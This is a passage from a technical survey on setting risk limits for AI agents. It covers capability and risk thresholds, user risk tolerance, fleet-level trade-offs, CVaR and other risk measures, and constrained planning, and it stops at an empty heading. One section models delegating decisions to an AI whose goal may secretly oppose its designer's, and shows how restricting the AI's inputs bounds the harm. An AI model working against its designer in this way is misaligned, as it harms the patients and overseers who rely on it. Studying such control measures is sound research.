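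Their proposals were for companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define these thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by probabilities. Koessler and colleagues found at the time that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, which call for extra safety measures once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI called its own "risk thresholds", although they contained no probabilities of harm. The EU's AI Act required developers to consider the probability of harm, but it identified models of concern by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵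 operations.

Koessler and colleagues recommended choosing a risk threshold first and using it to help set the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Analysts estimate that a model able to correct mistakes in laboratory work would add 0.05 points without safeguards and 0.005 points with them. Any model with that ability would then need the safeguards. The company tests for the ability, which is easier than estimating the probability of an attack each time it releases a model. Because the risk estimates were so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

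A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One proposed remedy is to have different assessors estimate the risk at each stage of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that nobody estimates the total directly. Another is for regulators to check the estimates. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the threshold.

### Asking the user

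When the harm would fall mainly on the user, there is a case for using the user's own risk tolerance. Two travellers can agree on how bad it is to miss a flight and on the odds of missing it, yet want to leave home at different times. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to treat this difference. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. An "off-the-shelf tool" is meant to get good results, and its developer sets or narrowly limits its attitude to risk.

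The choice between them depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious investor's retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the investor is cautious only as a way of getting money, they have lost nothing. If they also mind the risk itself, the adviser has done something they would object to, even though the bet paid off. The second view favours a proxy agent.

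An agent could also follow its user's tolerance within limits set by the developer, or start from a default and move partway toward the user's tolerance. Another option is for the developer to offer a menu, as investment firms do. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Customers can choose between the portfolios, but none consists entirely of stocks.

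A user's tolerance for risk is hard to measure. Economists often show people a list of paired gambles, one safer and one riskier, and note where they switch from one type to the other. A travel agent program could do this with itineraries. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, a trip with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The alternative has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so someone who cared only about the average would have no preference.

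In experiments by Holt and Laury, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse. Participants were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, especially when the stakes were high, so an agent that asks hypothetical questions during set-up may choose too lax a limit. Different methods of measuring risk tolerance also disagree about which people are more cautious than others.

Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general tendency, and a single trait explained about 60% of the variation in their attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with this question, on a scale from 0 to 10, and using the answer to assign one of five profiles. Someone who answers 0 or 1 gets an agent that plans to reach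 the airport six hours before an international flight. An answer of 4 to 6 means three hours, and 9 or 10 means one hour. The agent then adjusts to the user's choices in each area separately, so what it learns about flights doesn't affect how it handles investments.

To turn an answer of 7 into a value for Δ, the designer has to estimate how often each profile leads to the bad outcome and show the user that figure. If people who arrive two hours early miss one flight in 200, a user who accepts that profile after seeing the figure has accepted a Δ of 0.5%.

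Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that the estimate of a risk should be independent of the decision maker's preferences, which belong in the decision itself. An AI system used for such decisions must have the same attitude to risk as the person it supports, so that attitude has to be visible and adjustable. This gives designers a reason not to hide caution in the risk estimator. If an engineer doubles every estimated probability to be safe and a manager then halves the limit Δ for the same reason, the agent will be four times as strict as it would be without these changes, and neither may realise it.

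A user's tolerance is a poor guide when other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. They also cite the philosopher Lara Buchak, who recommends taking the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable when deciding for someone whose own attitude is unknown.

### One decision or a hundred thousand

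Such caution can lead to worse results when the same rule governs many agents. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma considers a computer that sends out rescue teams. It can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50% chance of saving three people at another. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A limit of, say, 10% on the probability of saving nobody would make the computer choose the certain rescue too.

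Now suppose a designer has to decide 100 independent cases of this kind at once. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% probability of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the cautious rule looks unreasonable. The agent might act for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designer or regulator who controls many such decisions. Thoma calls the question of which one it acts for the "moral proxy problem".

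Another of Thoma's cases is a problem for severity tiers. If a self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. A limit of 0.05% on the probability of killing two or more people would also rule out changing lanes. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, so the stricter limit on multiple deaths would lead to about 100 more deaths.

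The argument for risk neutrality is weaker when the odds are less favourable. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which still gives a slightly higher average than the certain rescue. But over 100 cases, taking that chance has about a 46% probability of saving fewer people than the cautious rule, and the advantage would become nearly certain only over many more cases. Shared errors are a greater problem. If every copy estimates the chance at 50% when it is really 30%, the fleet will save about 90 people per 100 cases instead of the cautious rule's 100, and more cases will make that loss more certain. Risk neutrality therefore suits harms that average out across a fleet, but it doesn't justify dropping the limit on a failure that would affect every copy at once.

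Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If the agent acts for the designer, a user may have to live with a death caused by a choice they would have rejected, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. If it acts for the user, it respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but the designer knowingly produces a fleet that will almost certainly do worse overall. Thoma argues that each context requires choosing one perspective, because the two describe different decisions. The choice can still vary with the harm, so a traveller could set the limit on missed flights while a regulator sets the limit on injuries to strangers.

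### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Everything so far assumes that the agent tries to do what it was designed to do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a designer decides which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who is harmed is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer can delegate the choice to an AI that knows more about the patients. The AI's goal is either the same as the designer's or the exact opposite, and the designer doesn't know which.

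The designer judges each arrangement by the score

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

where η is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more caution. This is a weight on the worst case, so it can't be converted directly into Δ. But it does show how accepting more downside risk changes what a designer is willing to delegate.

In the example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18–39, 7/10 of those aged 40–75 and 1/10 of those over 75. The designer delegates nothing when η is 0.90 or more. Below 0.90, the designer delegates decisions about the youngest group, where the right decision is least certain. The designer also delegates decisions about the middle group when η is below about 0.71, and about the oldest when it is below about 0.56.

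The order depends on how well the designer can protect each group by restricting the AI's information. For the youngest patients, the designer can choose inputs that guarantee at least a third of those selected will benefit, even if the AI is trying to do harm. For the oldest, no choice of inputs can guarantee more than a tenth.

Limiting the number of treatments is not enough. If the AI has unrestricted information about the youngest group and must treat 4/9 of them, the payoff is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst. A designer with η = 5/8 scores this at −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. If the designer restricts the inputs as described and has the AI treat only a sixth of the group, the payoff ranges from −1/18 to 1/6, and the score rises to 1/36. Fudenberg and Liang show that with unrestricted information, changing the treatment rate changes the best-case gain and the worst-case loss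 by the same amount. An operator who only caps how often an agent may act could face the same problem, although real systems are unlikely to be perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile.

### Letting the limit rise with the reward

A fixed Δ allows the same risk for a trivial task as for a valuable one. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, illustrate the problem with an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even when the most interesting samples are beside them. With a high limit, it goes near obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They therefore make the limit a function of the expected reward:

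maximise E[total reward] subject to Pr(failure) ≤ Δ(E[total reward])

The function Δ(x) never decreases as the expected reward x rises. It is also concave, which means that each additional unit of reward permits no more extra risk than the unit before it. One of the functions they use is

Δ(x) = (1 − e^(−0.4x)) × (0.015 + 0.001x)

The table applies it to three invented routes.

| Route | Expected reward | Probability of failure | Limit at that reward | Permitted? |
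|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the rocks | 2.0 | 0.5% | 0.94% | Yes |
| Beside the rocks | 4.0 | 1.4% | 1.52% | Yes |
| Through a gap in the rocks | 4.2 | 2.0% | 1.56% | No |

The vehicle takes the route beside the rocks. A fixed risk limit of 1% would keep it far from them, and a limit of 2% would send it through a narrow gap for an extra reward of 0.2. In a simulation by Ayton and Williams, the vehicle went through the gap in some runs where its measurements indicated a high reward, and turned away in others where the measurements were low.

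If the limit rises with the promised reward, overestimating the reward can let the agent take too much risk. For example, if the vehicle estimates the reward beyond the gap as 7 instead of 4.2, the limit rises to 2.07% and the gap becomes permissible. Under a fixed limit, a mistake about the reward can make the agent choose the wrong permitted route, but it can't make a forbidden route permitted. The problem is worse if someone can influence the estimate, such as a user who exaggerates a task's importance, or if the user gets the reward while other people bear the risk.

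Combining tasks can raise the limit as well. Under Δ(x) = 0.004x, another function that Ayton and Williams use, a completely safe task worth 5 adds two percentage points to the permitted risk. The planner can then include an unrelated task that would have been too dangerous on its own.

A designer can contain these problems by adding a ceiling, so that the limit is the lower of Δ(x) and a fixed maximum. The resulting function is still concave and never decreases, so Ayton and Williams's method still applies. With a ceiling of 1.8%, the vehicle could still take the route beside the rocks, but it could not go through the gap, however large the promised reward.

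## Choosing between a probability limit and other measures of risk

A limit on the probability of a bad outcome does not depend on how severe the outcome is. That is reasonable for a crash that always destroys the vehicle, but many agents can have either minor or serious failures. Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning use several other measures of risk, most of which depend on the size of the loss. To use them, a designer has to assign a number to every loss, and the resulting limits are usually harder to explain and check.

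### Two policies that fail equally often

Suppose a warehouse robot can follow one of two policies. Under both, 99% of runs cost nothing. In the other 1%, the "box policy" drops a box, which costs $10, and the "shelf policy" pulls down a shelf, which costs $1,000. The table shows seven measures of L, the total loss in a run.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Box policy | Shelf policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
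| Probability of a loss | Pr(L > 0) | How often something goes wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost | E[L] | The average loss per run | $0.10 | $10 |
| Variance | E[(L − E[L])²] | How widely losses spread around their average | 0.99 | 9,900 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.01 | (1/θ) ln E[e^(θL)] | The certain loss that would be as bad as the gamble | $0.11 | $540 |
| Value at risk, 5% | The smallest z with Pr(L > z) ≤ 0.05 | The loss that at most 5% of runs exceed | $0 | $0 |
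| CVaR, 5% | The minimum over z of z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/0.05 | The average loss over the worst 5% of runs | $2 | $200 |
| Worst case | max L | The largest possible loss | $10 | $1,000 |

With Δ = 1%, the robot may follow either policy, although expected cost and CVaR are both 100 times higher for the shelf policy. The worst 5% of the shelf policy's runs are the 1% that fail plus another 4% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 0.01 × $1,000 / 0.05 = $200. Value at risk at the 5% level is zero for both policies because fewer than 5% of runs fail. At the 0.5% level, it would be $1,000 for the shelf policy and $10 for the other.

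### Average, spread and exponential utility

The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost, E[L] ≤ d. It suits costs that arise often and average out, such as fuel or wear. If a failed run has a cost of 1 and every other run has a cost of 0, the constraint is the same as a probability limit. In other cases, an agent that meets the constraint may still have a cost above d on most runs.

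*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example in which a policy meets a limit on average cost but exceeds that limit in most runs. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. Its average total cost must be at most 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of runs it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2. A policy with an average cost of exactly 1.95 would exceed 1.95 in at least 95% of runs. When losses are never negative, a limit on average cost does imply a weak probability limit. For example, if the average loss is at most $10, no more than 1% of runs can lose $1,000 or more.

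Variance is useful when consistency is the goal. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer it because it corresponds to what engineers mean by process variability. But variance can give absurd results as a measure of danger. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares a controller whose loss is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another whose loss is 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four conditions. The first is never worse and sometimes better. Yet the sum of its mean and variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this sum would choose the worse controller. It could even reduce the sum by wasting fuel on its best runs.

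Exponential utility avoids that problem, since a higher cost always gives a worse score. Howard and Matheson applied it to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), with one algorithm for processes that end and another for those that continue indefinitely. For small θ, the score is roughly the average loss plus θ/2 times the variance. Exponential utility also has constant risk sensitivity, meaning the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on what it has already won or lost.

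But θ is hard to choose. If θ were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the shelf policy's score would fall from $540 to $17, and neither value of θ corresponds to a probability that a manager could approve. The scores can also grow exponentially with θ, which causes numerical trouble in problems of moderate size. With discounting, the best policy may have to change over time even when the state does not. Porteus proposed a modified version of the problem in 1975 in which the agent can use the same rule at every step, and *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) provides learning algorithms for it. It remains unclear how well the resulting policy does on the original criterion.

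### Value at risk and CVaR

A value-at-risk constraint is a probability limit in another notation:

VaR_α(L) ≤ ℓ exactly when Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ α

A manager who accepts "at most a 1% chance of losing more than $500" has set a value-at-risk constraint, where the negative outcome is a loss above $500 and the probability limit Δ is 1%.

Value at risk is a poor quantity to minimise because it ignores how large the losses are beyond the chosen level. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one option loses 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a second loses 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second. An agent that minimised it would therefore accept a 20% chance of losing 10 billion to reduce the middle loss by 0.01, whereas an agent that minimised CVaR would choose the first option.

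*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) made CVaR practical with a technique that calculates value at risk while optimising CVaR. In the formula in the table, z is like an amount set aside to cover losses. The designer adds to z the average loss beyond it, divided by α, and looks for the z that makes the total smallest. That z is a value at risk. With a finite list of scenarios, the problem often reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve at large scale.

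Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. This definition can give the wrong value when several outcomes have the same loss. In the warehouse example the value at risk is zero, so the average includes every run and comes to $0.10 and $10 instead of $2 and $200. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such cases, which are common when the probabilities come from a finite sample.

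The average of the worst cases can't be smaller than the mildest of them, so a CVaR constraint implies a probability limit:

CVaR_α(L) ≤ ℓ implies Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ α

A policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the CVaR constraint. Both warehouse policies have at most a 5% chance of losing more than $100, but only the box policy keeps its 5% CVaR below $100. How much stricter the CVaR constraint is depends on the distribution of losses. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses CVaR to steer robots through crowds, gives a formula for normally distributed uncertainty. By that formula, a CVaR constraint at the 5% level limits the chance of a violation to about 2%, and one at the 1% level limits it to about 0.4%.

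When every failure costs the same amount c, CVaR adds no information to the probability of failure p. If p is no more than α, CVaR equals c × p/α, so a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on p. A designer can therefore keep the probability limit if the bad outcome is a yes-or-no event. Majumdar and Pavone agree that chance constraints suit events such as collisions, and their objection applies when outcomes vary in cost.

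### What a designer gives up with CVaR

Like a penalty, CVaR requires a common unit for all losses, which is hard to choose when one outcome is a delay and another is an injury. Severity tiers avoid this problem because the designer only has to rank the outcomes by severity. For example, limiting the probability of any loss to 1% and the probability of a loss of $500 or more to 0.1% would permit the box policy and forbid the shelf policy. But the top tier has no upper limit, so a loss of $1,000 counts the same as a loss of $1 million.

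CVaR is also harder to explain than a probability limit. A traveller can easily understand a promise to keep the chance of a missed flight below 1%. A promise that "the 5% CVaR of your delay is at most three hours" needs an explanation. It limits the average delay over the worst 5% of trips, so some of those trips can be delayed by much more than three hours.

Checking the promise against data is harder. Suppose a third policy loses $10 in 0.99% of runs and $1 million in 0.01%. It fails 1% of the time, like the other two, so an auditor who watches 1,000 runs will see about ten failures. But there is a 90% chance that none of them will be a million-dollar loss, and the auditor will then estimate the 5% CVaR at about $2 when it is about $2,000. The estimated probability of failure will be roughly right whether or not a million-dollar loss appears.

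### Disliking risk and limiting it

A designer can put a risk measure in the agent's objective or in a constraint, and this decision can matter more than which measure the designer uses. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, with rewards and risks measured in the same unit.

| Route | Expected reward | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 97 | 10 |
| Main road | 100 | 40 |
| Cliff road | 130 | 120 |

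If the robot maximises reward subject to CVaR ≤ 50, it takes the main road. The limit rules out the cliff road, and the quiet road's lower risk does not count in its favour because the main road is already within the limit. If the robot instead maximises reward minus 0.2 × CVaR, the cliff road scores 106, the quiet road 95 and the main road 92, so it takes the cliff road, or the quiet road if the cliff road is closed. Putting risk in the objective therefore makes the robot more cautious than the limit does when reducing risk sacrifices little reward, and less cautious when a riskier road offers much more reward.

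The two uses can be combined. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robots with an objective that gives more weight to runs that went badly, while also limiting expected cost. These robots earned more reward at the permitted cost than robots trained to maximise average reward under the same limit. The researchers attribute this to the extra weight keeping the training focused on situations the robots handled poorly. Giving bad runs more weight can therefore help an agent learn, even if its designer is not averse to risk.

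### Which measures are coherent

Majumdar and Pavone ask what properties a sensible measure of risk should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner pay a deposit to cover what the robot might cost, with all costs in money. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and they propose six axioms for it:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
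- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum, because neither robot offsets the other.
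- Law invariance: robots with the same probabilities of the same costs pay the same deposit.

In finance, a measure that satisfies the first four properties is called coherent. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six. The sum of mean and variance satisfies only law invariance, and exponential utility satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. Value at risk satisfies all but subadditivity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision took this kind of argument seriously and in 2014 replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

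The value at risk for two robots together can exceed the sum of their separate values. Suppose each robot has an independent 4% chance of losing $100. The 5% value at risk is zero for each robot alone but $100 for the pair, because the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. With CVaR, the deposit would be $80 for each robot alone and about $103 for the pair. The pair's deposit is less than the combined $160 because both robots are unlikely to fail together.

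This matters less if one limit covers the whole fleet, since there are no separate deposits to add up. The axioms also assume that money can measure every cost, and designers often choose a probability limit because it can't. Majumdar and Pavone themselves wonder whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot upright while it looks at a target, because the robot can't do one without the other.

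Any coherent measure is useful when the probabilities are uncertain, because it equals the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original estimate does. The shelf policy's CVaR of $200 is the average cost it would have if shelves fell in 20% of runs instead of 1%.

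### Why CVaR is hard to plan with

Most planning and learning algorithms work one step at a time. They use the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state (the expected total reward from it) is the reward for the next step plus the average value of the states that may follow. The probability of failure has a similar equation, in which the probability from one state is the average of the probabilities from the states that may follow. CVaR does not, because whether a run belongs to the worst 5% depends on what the agent has already lost and on how badly other runs could have gone.

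For example, suppose a robot's owner requires the average cost over the worst two-thirds of cases to be at most 30. There is a 50% chance of wet weather. The robot's plan costs 0, 20 or 40 with equal probability in wet weather, so the worst two-thirds of cases average 30. In dry weather it always costs 30. The plan therefore meets the limit in either kind of weather. Before the weather is known, the worst two-thirds of cases are the 40 and all the 30s, which average 32.5, so the plan fails. Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of time consistency. It can lead a planner to reject a plan that it would accept later, whatever happened in the meantime.

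One remedy is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, so that the current risk is the CVaR of the sum of the next step's cost and the risk remaining after it. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this nested form for sequential decisions, though they concede that the result is harder to interpret. The nested form can also be very cautious. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of entering a hazardous area and, once there, a 5% chance of losing $1,000. The loss occurs in 0.25% of runs, and the ordinary 5% CVaR is $50. The nested CVaR is $1,000, the same as for a certain loss.

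The other remedy is to keep measuring CVaR over the whole run, known as static CVaR, and give the agent a memory. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the agent needs to remember only one extra number, a budget that tracks the reward so far. The budget is roughly how much the agent can still lose before further losses count towards the bad tail. The planner finds the best policy for every possible budget, then picks the best starting budget for the chosen risk level.

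*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this method. The agent gets no feedback until the end of the run, which makes learning slow. The step-by-step calculation is also guaranteed to reach the right answer only within a restricted class of functions. If the planner searches among bounded functions, which are convenient to compute with, the calculation converges to zero everywhere and gives no basis for choosing an action.

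They fix this by scoring each step by the change in the shortfall, the amount by which losses exceed the budget. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the remaining budget is 15 and each crater causes a loss of 10. The first crater leaves 5 of the budget and scores 0. The second exceeds the budget by 5 and scores −5. The total is the same as before, but the agent now receives a score at each step, and the calculation converges to the right answer from any bounded starting point.

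Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a small grid of craters, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. They divided the budget into 5,000 values and simulated 10,000 runs for each risk level. As the level fell from 100%, where only the average matters, to 1%, the robot entered fewer craters. Somewhere between 60% and 50%, it switched from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer route. A single training run produced the policies for all risk levels. The experiments cover only problems small enough for the computer to store a value for every state and budget. Unlike Geibel's definition of risk, the method also discounts losses, so a crater late in the run counts for less than an early one.

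Muni and colleagues also report flaws in some earlier shortcuts. Other researchers have shown that one popular way of breaking CVaR into steps doesn't find the best policy, and several methods that learn the whole distribution of returns optimise neither the static nor the nested version. A designer who buys a "CVaR agent" should therefore ask which version it optimises and whether anyone has proved that it does.

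### What a reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that designers usually cannot build the desired attitude to risk into the reward and use a standard algorithm if the reward is Markovian, which means that it depends only on the current state and action. They show that if two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total under one is the total under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markovian reward can therefore produce the logarithm or exponential of another's total, as the standard models of risk aversion require. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, but a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action.

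They prove a similar result for aims of the form "maximise one expected total, provided that another reaches a set level". Except in trivial cases, no Markovian reward ranks all policies the way such an aim does. The three-state example of Brázdil and colleagues shows why a penalty is not enough. With Δ = 0.6, the best policy is the mixed one, which plays *a* once and sometimes a second time. Playing exactly once ranks second, and stopping immediately ranks third. Always playing twice ranks last because its risk is above the threshold.

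If a penalty c for reaching the error state replaces the threshold, each policy scores its expected reward minus c times its risk. The mixed policy beats playing once only if 1.19 − 0.6c > 1 − 0.5c, which requires c to be below 1.9. Stopping immediately beats playing twice only if 1.475 − 0.75c < 0, which requires c to be above about 1.97, so no penalty satisfies both conditions.

This doesn't contradict Askew's method of searching for a penalty that meets a threshold. Askew needed only a good policy for one known reservoir, whereas Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. They chose the stricter test because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters. Even in the three-state example, the search ends at c = 1.9, where playing once, playing twice and the mixture all score the same, so the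 planner still has to work out how often to play twice.

A designer can work around the result by adding information to the state. If each state records the whole history, a reward can depend on anything that has happened. The budget in Muni and colleagues' method is a compact version of this that records just enough of the past for CVaR. The result is a bigger obstacle for systems that learn a reward from people's choices, because most of them assume a Markovian reward. If the people were keeping some risk below a limit, Skalse and Abate's results imply that the learned reward will misrepresent what they wanted.

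### Two recent methods and their results

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a broad family of measures that includes CVaR. For a random reward Z, the general formula is

the maximum over t of t + E[g(Z − t)]

Here t is an amount taken for certain, and the function g sets the value of any surplus or shortfall relative to t. With g(u) = −max(−u, 0)/α, the formula gives the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. Fixing t leaves an ordinary problem with an adjusted reward, so a designer can use an existing learning algorithm and update t between rounds of training.

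The method applies the measure to single steps rather than to a run's total, so it limits how bad the worst steps are, wherever they occur. The score is the same whether 1% of runs are unsafe from beginning to end or every run is unsafe for 1% of the time, spread evenly. That may be acceptable for a speed limit, but it is the wrong measure for limiting the probability of a failed run, because 1% of runs have a failure in the first case and 100% in the second.

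In four simulated navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no safety constraint. The unconstrained agent averaged between 38 and 207 unsafe steps per episode, while theirs averaged 0.0 in every task. Their agent's reward was lower in three tasks (2.6 against 24.3 for pressing buttons, 39.2 against 60.2 for circling and 13.6 against 21.9 for reaching a goal) but higher when the robot had to push an object (2.4 against 0.9). The averages of 0.0 are good evidence that the agent learned to avoid danger, but they cover only the last ten episodes, so they can't show that violations are rarer than, say, one episode in a hundred. Each step in these tasks is either safe or unsafe, so CVaR had no differences in severity to measure.

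Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, limit the CVaR of an agent's cumulative cost. Yang and colleagues had earlier done this by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution, which makes CVaR easy to calculate from the mean and variance but can understate the risk of rare disasters. At the 1% level, it would put the shelf policy's CVaR at about $275 instead of the true $1,000. Keswani and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the whole distribution of costs. They also raise the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever the measured CVaR of recent episodes is over the limit, so the penalty rises even if the network underestimates the risk. The network's estimate is still less reliable further into the tail. Under their bound, the error in a 5% CVaR can be up to about 4.5 times the network's typical error across the distribution.

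The experiments compared the CVaR-constrained method with five others on ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. It had the lowest average cost in seven tasks, including one tie, and its average cost stayed below 25 in all ten. It also earned the highest reward in four of the six tasks with a speed limit. But in a task where a simple robot moves in a circle, it earned 46.7 at an average cost of 19.2, while a method that constrains only expected cost earned 69.6 at an average cost of 4.0. These averages don't show whether the CVaR was within the limit. For a hopping robot, the average cost was 12.5 with a spread of 23.4 between training runs, which suggests that some runs went well over 25.

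The limit in their driving simulation was much stricter, at an average of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode, and no method met it. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable traffic, though their agent settled at a lower average than the others. A designer working on a real car would have to treat missing the limit as a failed test, whichever risk measure the training used.

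### Matching the measure to the task

The table applies only when the designer can estimate the quantities involved. Several rows can apply to the same agent, which might have a probability limit on injuries, an expected-cost limit on fuel and a CVaR limit on property damage.

| Task | Suitable form | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a yes-or-no event, such as a crash or entry into a no-fly zone | Probability limit | Ignores severity |
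| Avoiding harms of different severity that have no common unit, such as delays and injuries | One probability limit per severity tier | Ignores differences within a tier |
| Limiting losses that vary widely but share a unit, such as money | CVaR constraint | Hard to explain, and needs a lot of data on rare losses |
| Controlling frequent small costs, such as fuel and wear | Expected-cost constraint | Single runs may often exceed the limit |
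| Deciding how much to hold in reserve, such as battery charge that will cover 99% of trips | Value at risk | Ignores the size of any shortfall |
| Keeping a process consistent, such as the thickness of a manufactured part | Variance penalty | Counts unusually good results as risk |
| Acting for someone who dislikes risk at every level, such as a cautious investor | Exponential utility or CVaR in the objective | Sets no ceiling on the risk |
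| Keeping a controller on its path when disturbances have known bounds | Worst case | Often too cautious outside low-level control |

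## Building the threshold into a planner that knows the odds

If a designer has a model that gives the probability of every result of every action, a planner can build a limit on the probability of failure into its calculations. Engineers often have such a model for a spacecraft or a drone, while an agent without one has to learn from experience. Standard planning methods add up a penalty for each step, but the probability of failure over a whole run doesn't add up that way. Ono, Pavone and colleagues handle this by turning the limit into a penalty for failure and having the computer search for the right size of penalty.

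### From a limit to a price

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works backwards from the last step. In each state it picks the action with the lowest sum of immediate penalty and expected later penalties. If a vehicle has an independent 10% chance of being inside an obstacle at each of two steps, the chance that this happens at least once is 19%, not 20%, because in 1% of runs it happens twice. How much the second step adds to the total therefore depends on what happened at the first, and a plain sum of step penalties can't represent that.

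Ono, Pavone and colleagues replace the probability with the expected number of violations, which is the average number of steps per run that the vehicle spends in a forbidden state. In the example it is 0.2. The sum of the separate risks is again an upper limit, by a rule called Boole's inequality:

Pr(at least one violation) ≤ Σₖ Pr(violation at step k) = E[number of violations]

A plan that keeps the expected number of violations at or below Δ therefore also keeps the probability of failure at or below Δ.

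The next step is to charge a price λ for each violation, so that the planner minimises

E[total cost + λ × number of violations]

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalty, which dynamic programming can solve. A second backward pass gives the expected number of violations under the resulting policy. That number never rises when λ rises, so the algorithm can search for the smallest λ that keeps it within Δ. It keeps one value of λ that is too low to meet the limit and one that is high enough, and narrows the interval between them. When the possible error is small enough, it returns the policy for the higher value, which meets the limit.

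Askew's penalty search for reservoirs used the same idea. Ono, Pavone and colleagues add a proof that the returned plan's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost under the substitute limit by at most λ times the unused risk, which is Δ minus the plan's expected number of violations. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) described the algorithm as an addition to a tool that plans a Mars landing together with the drive that follows.

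### Results in simulation

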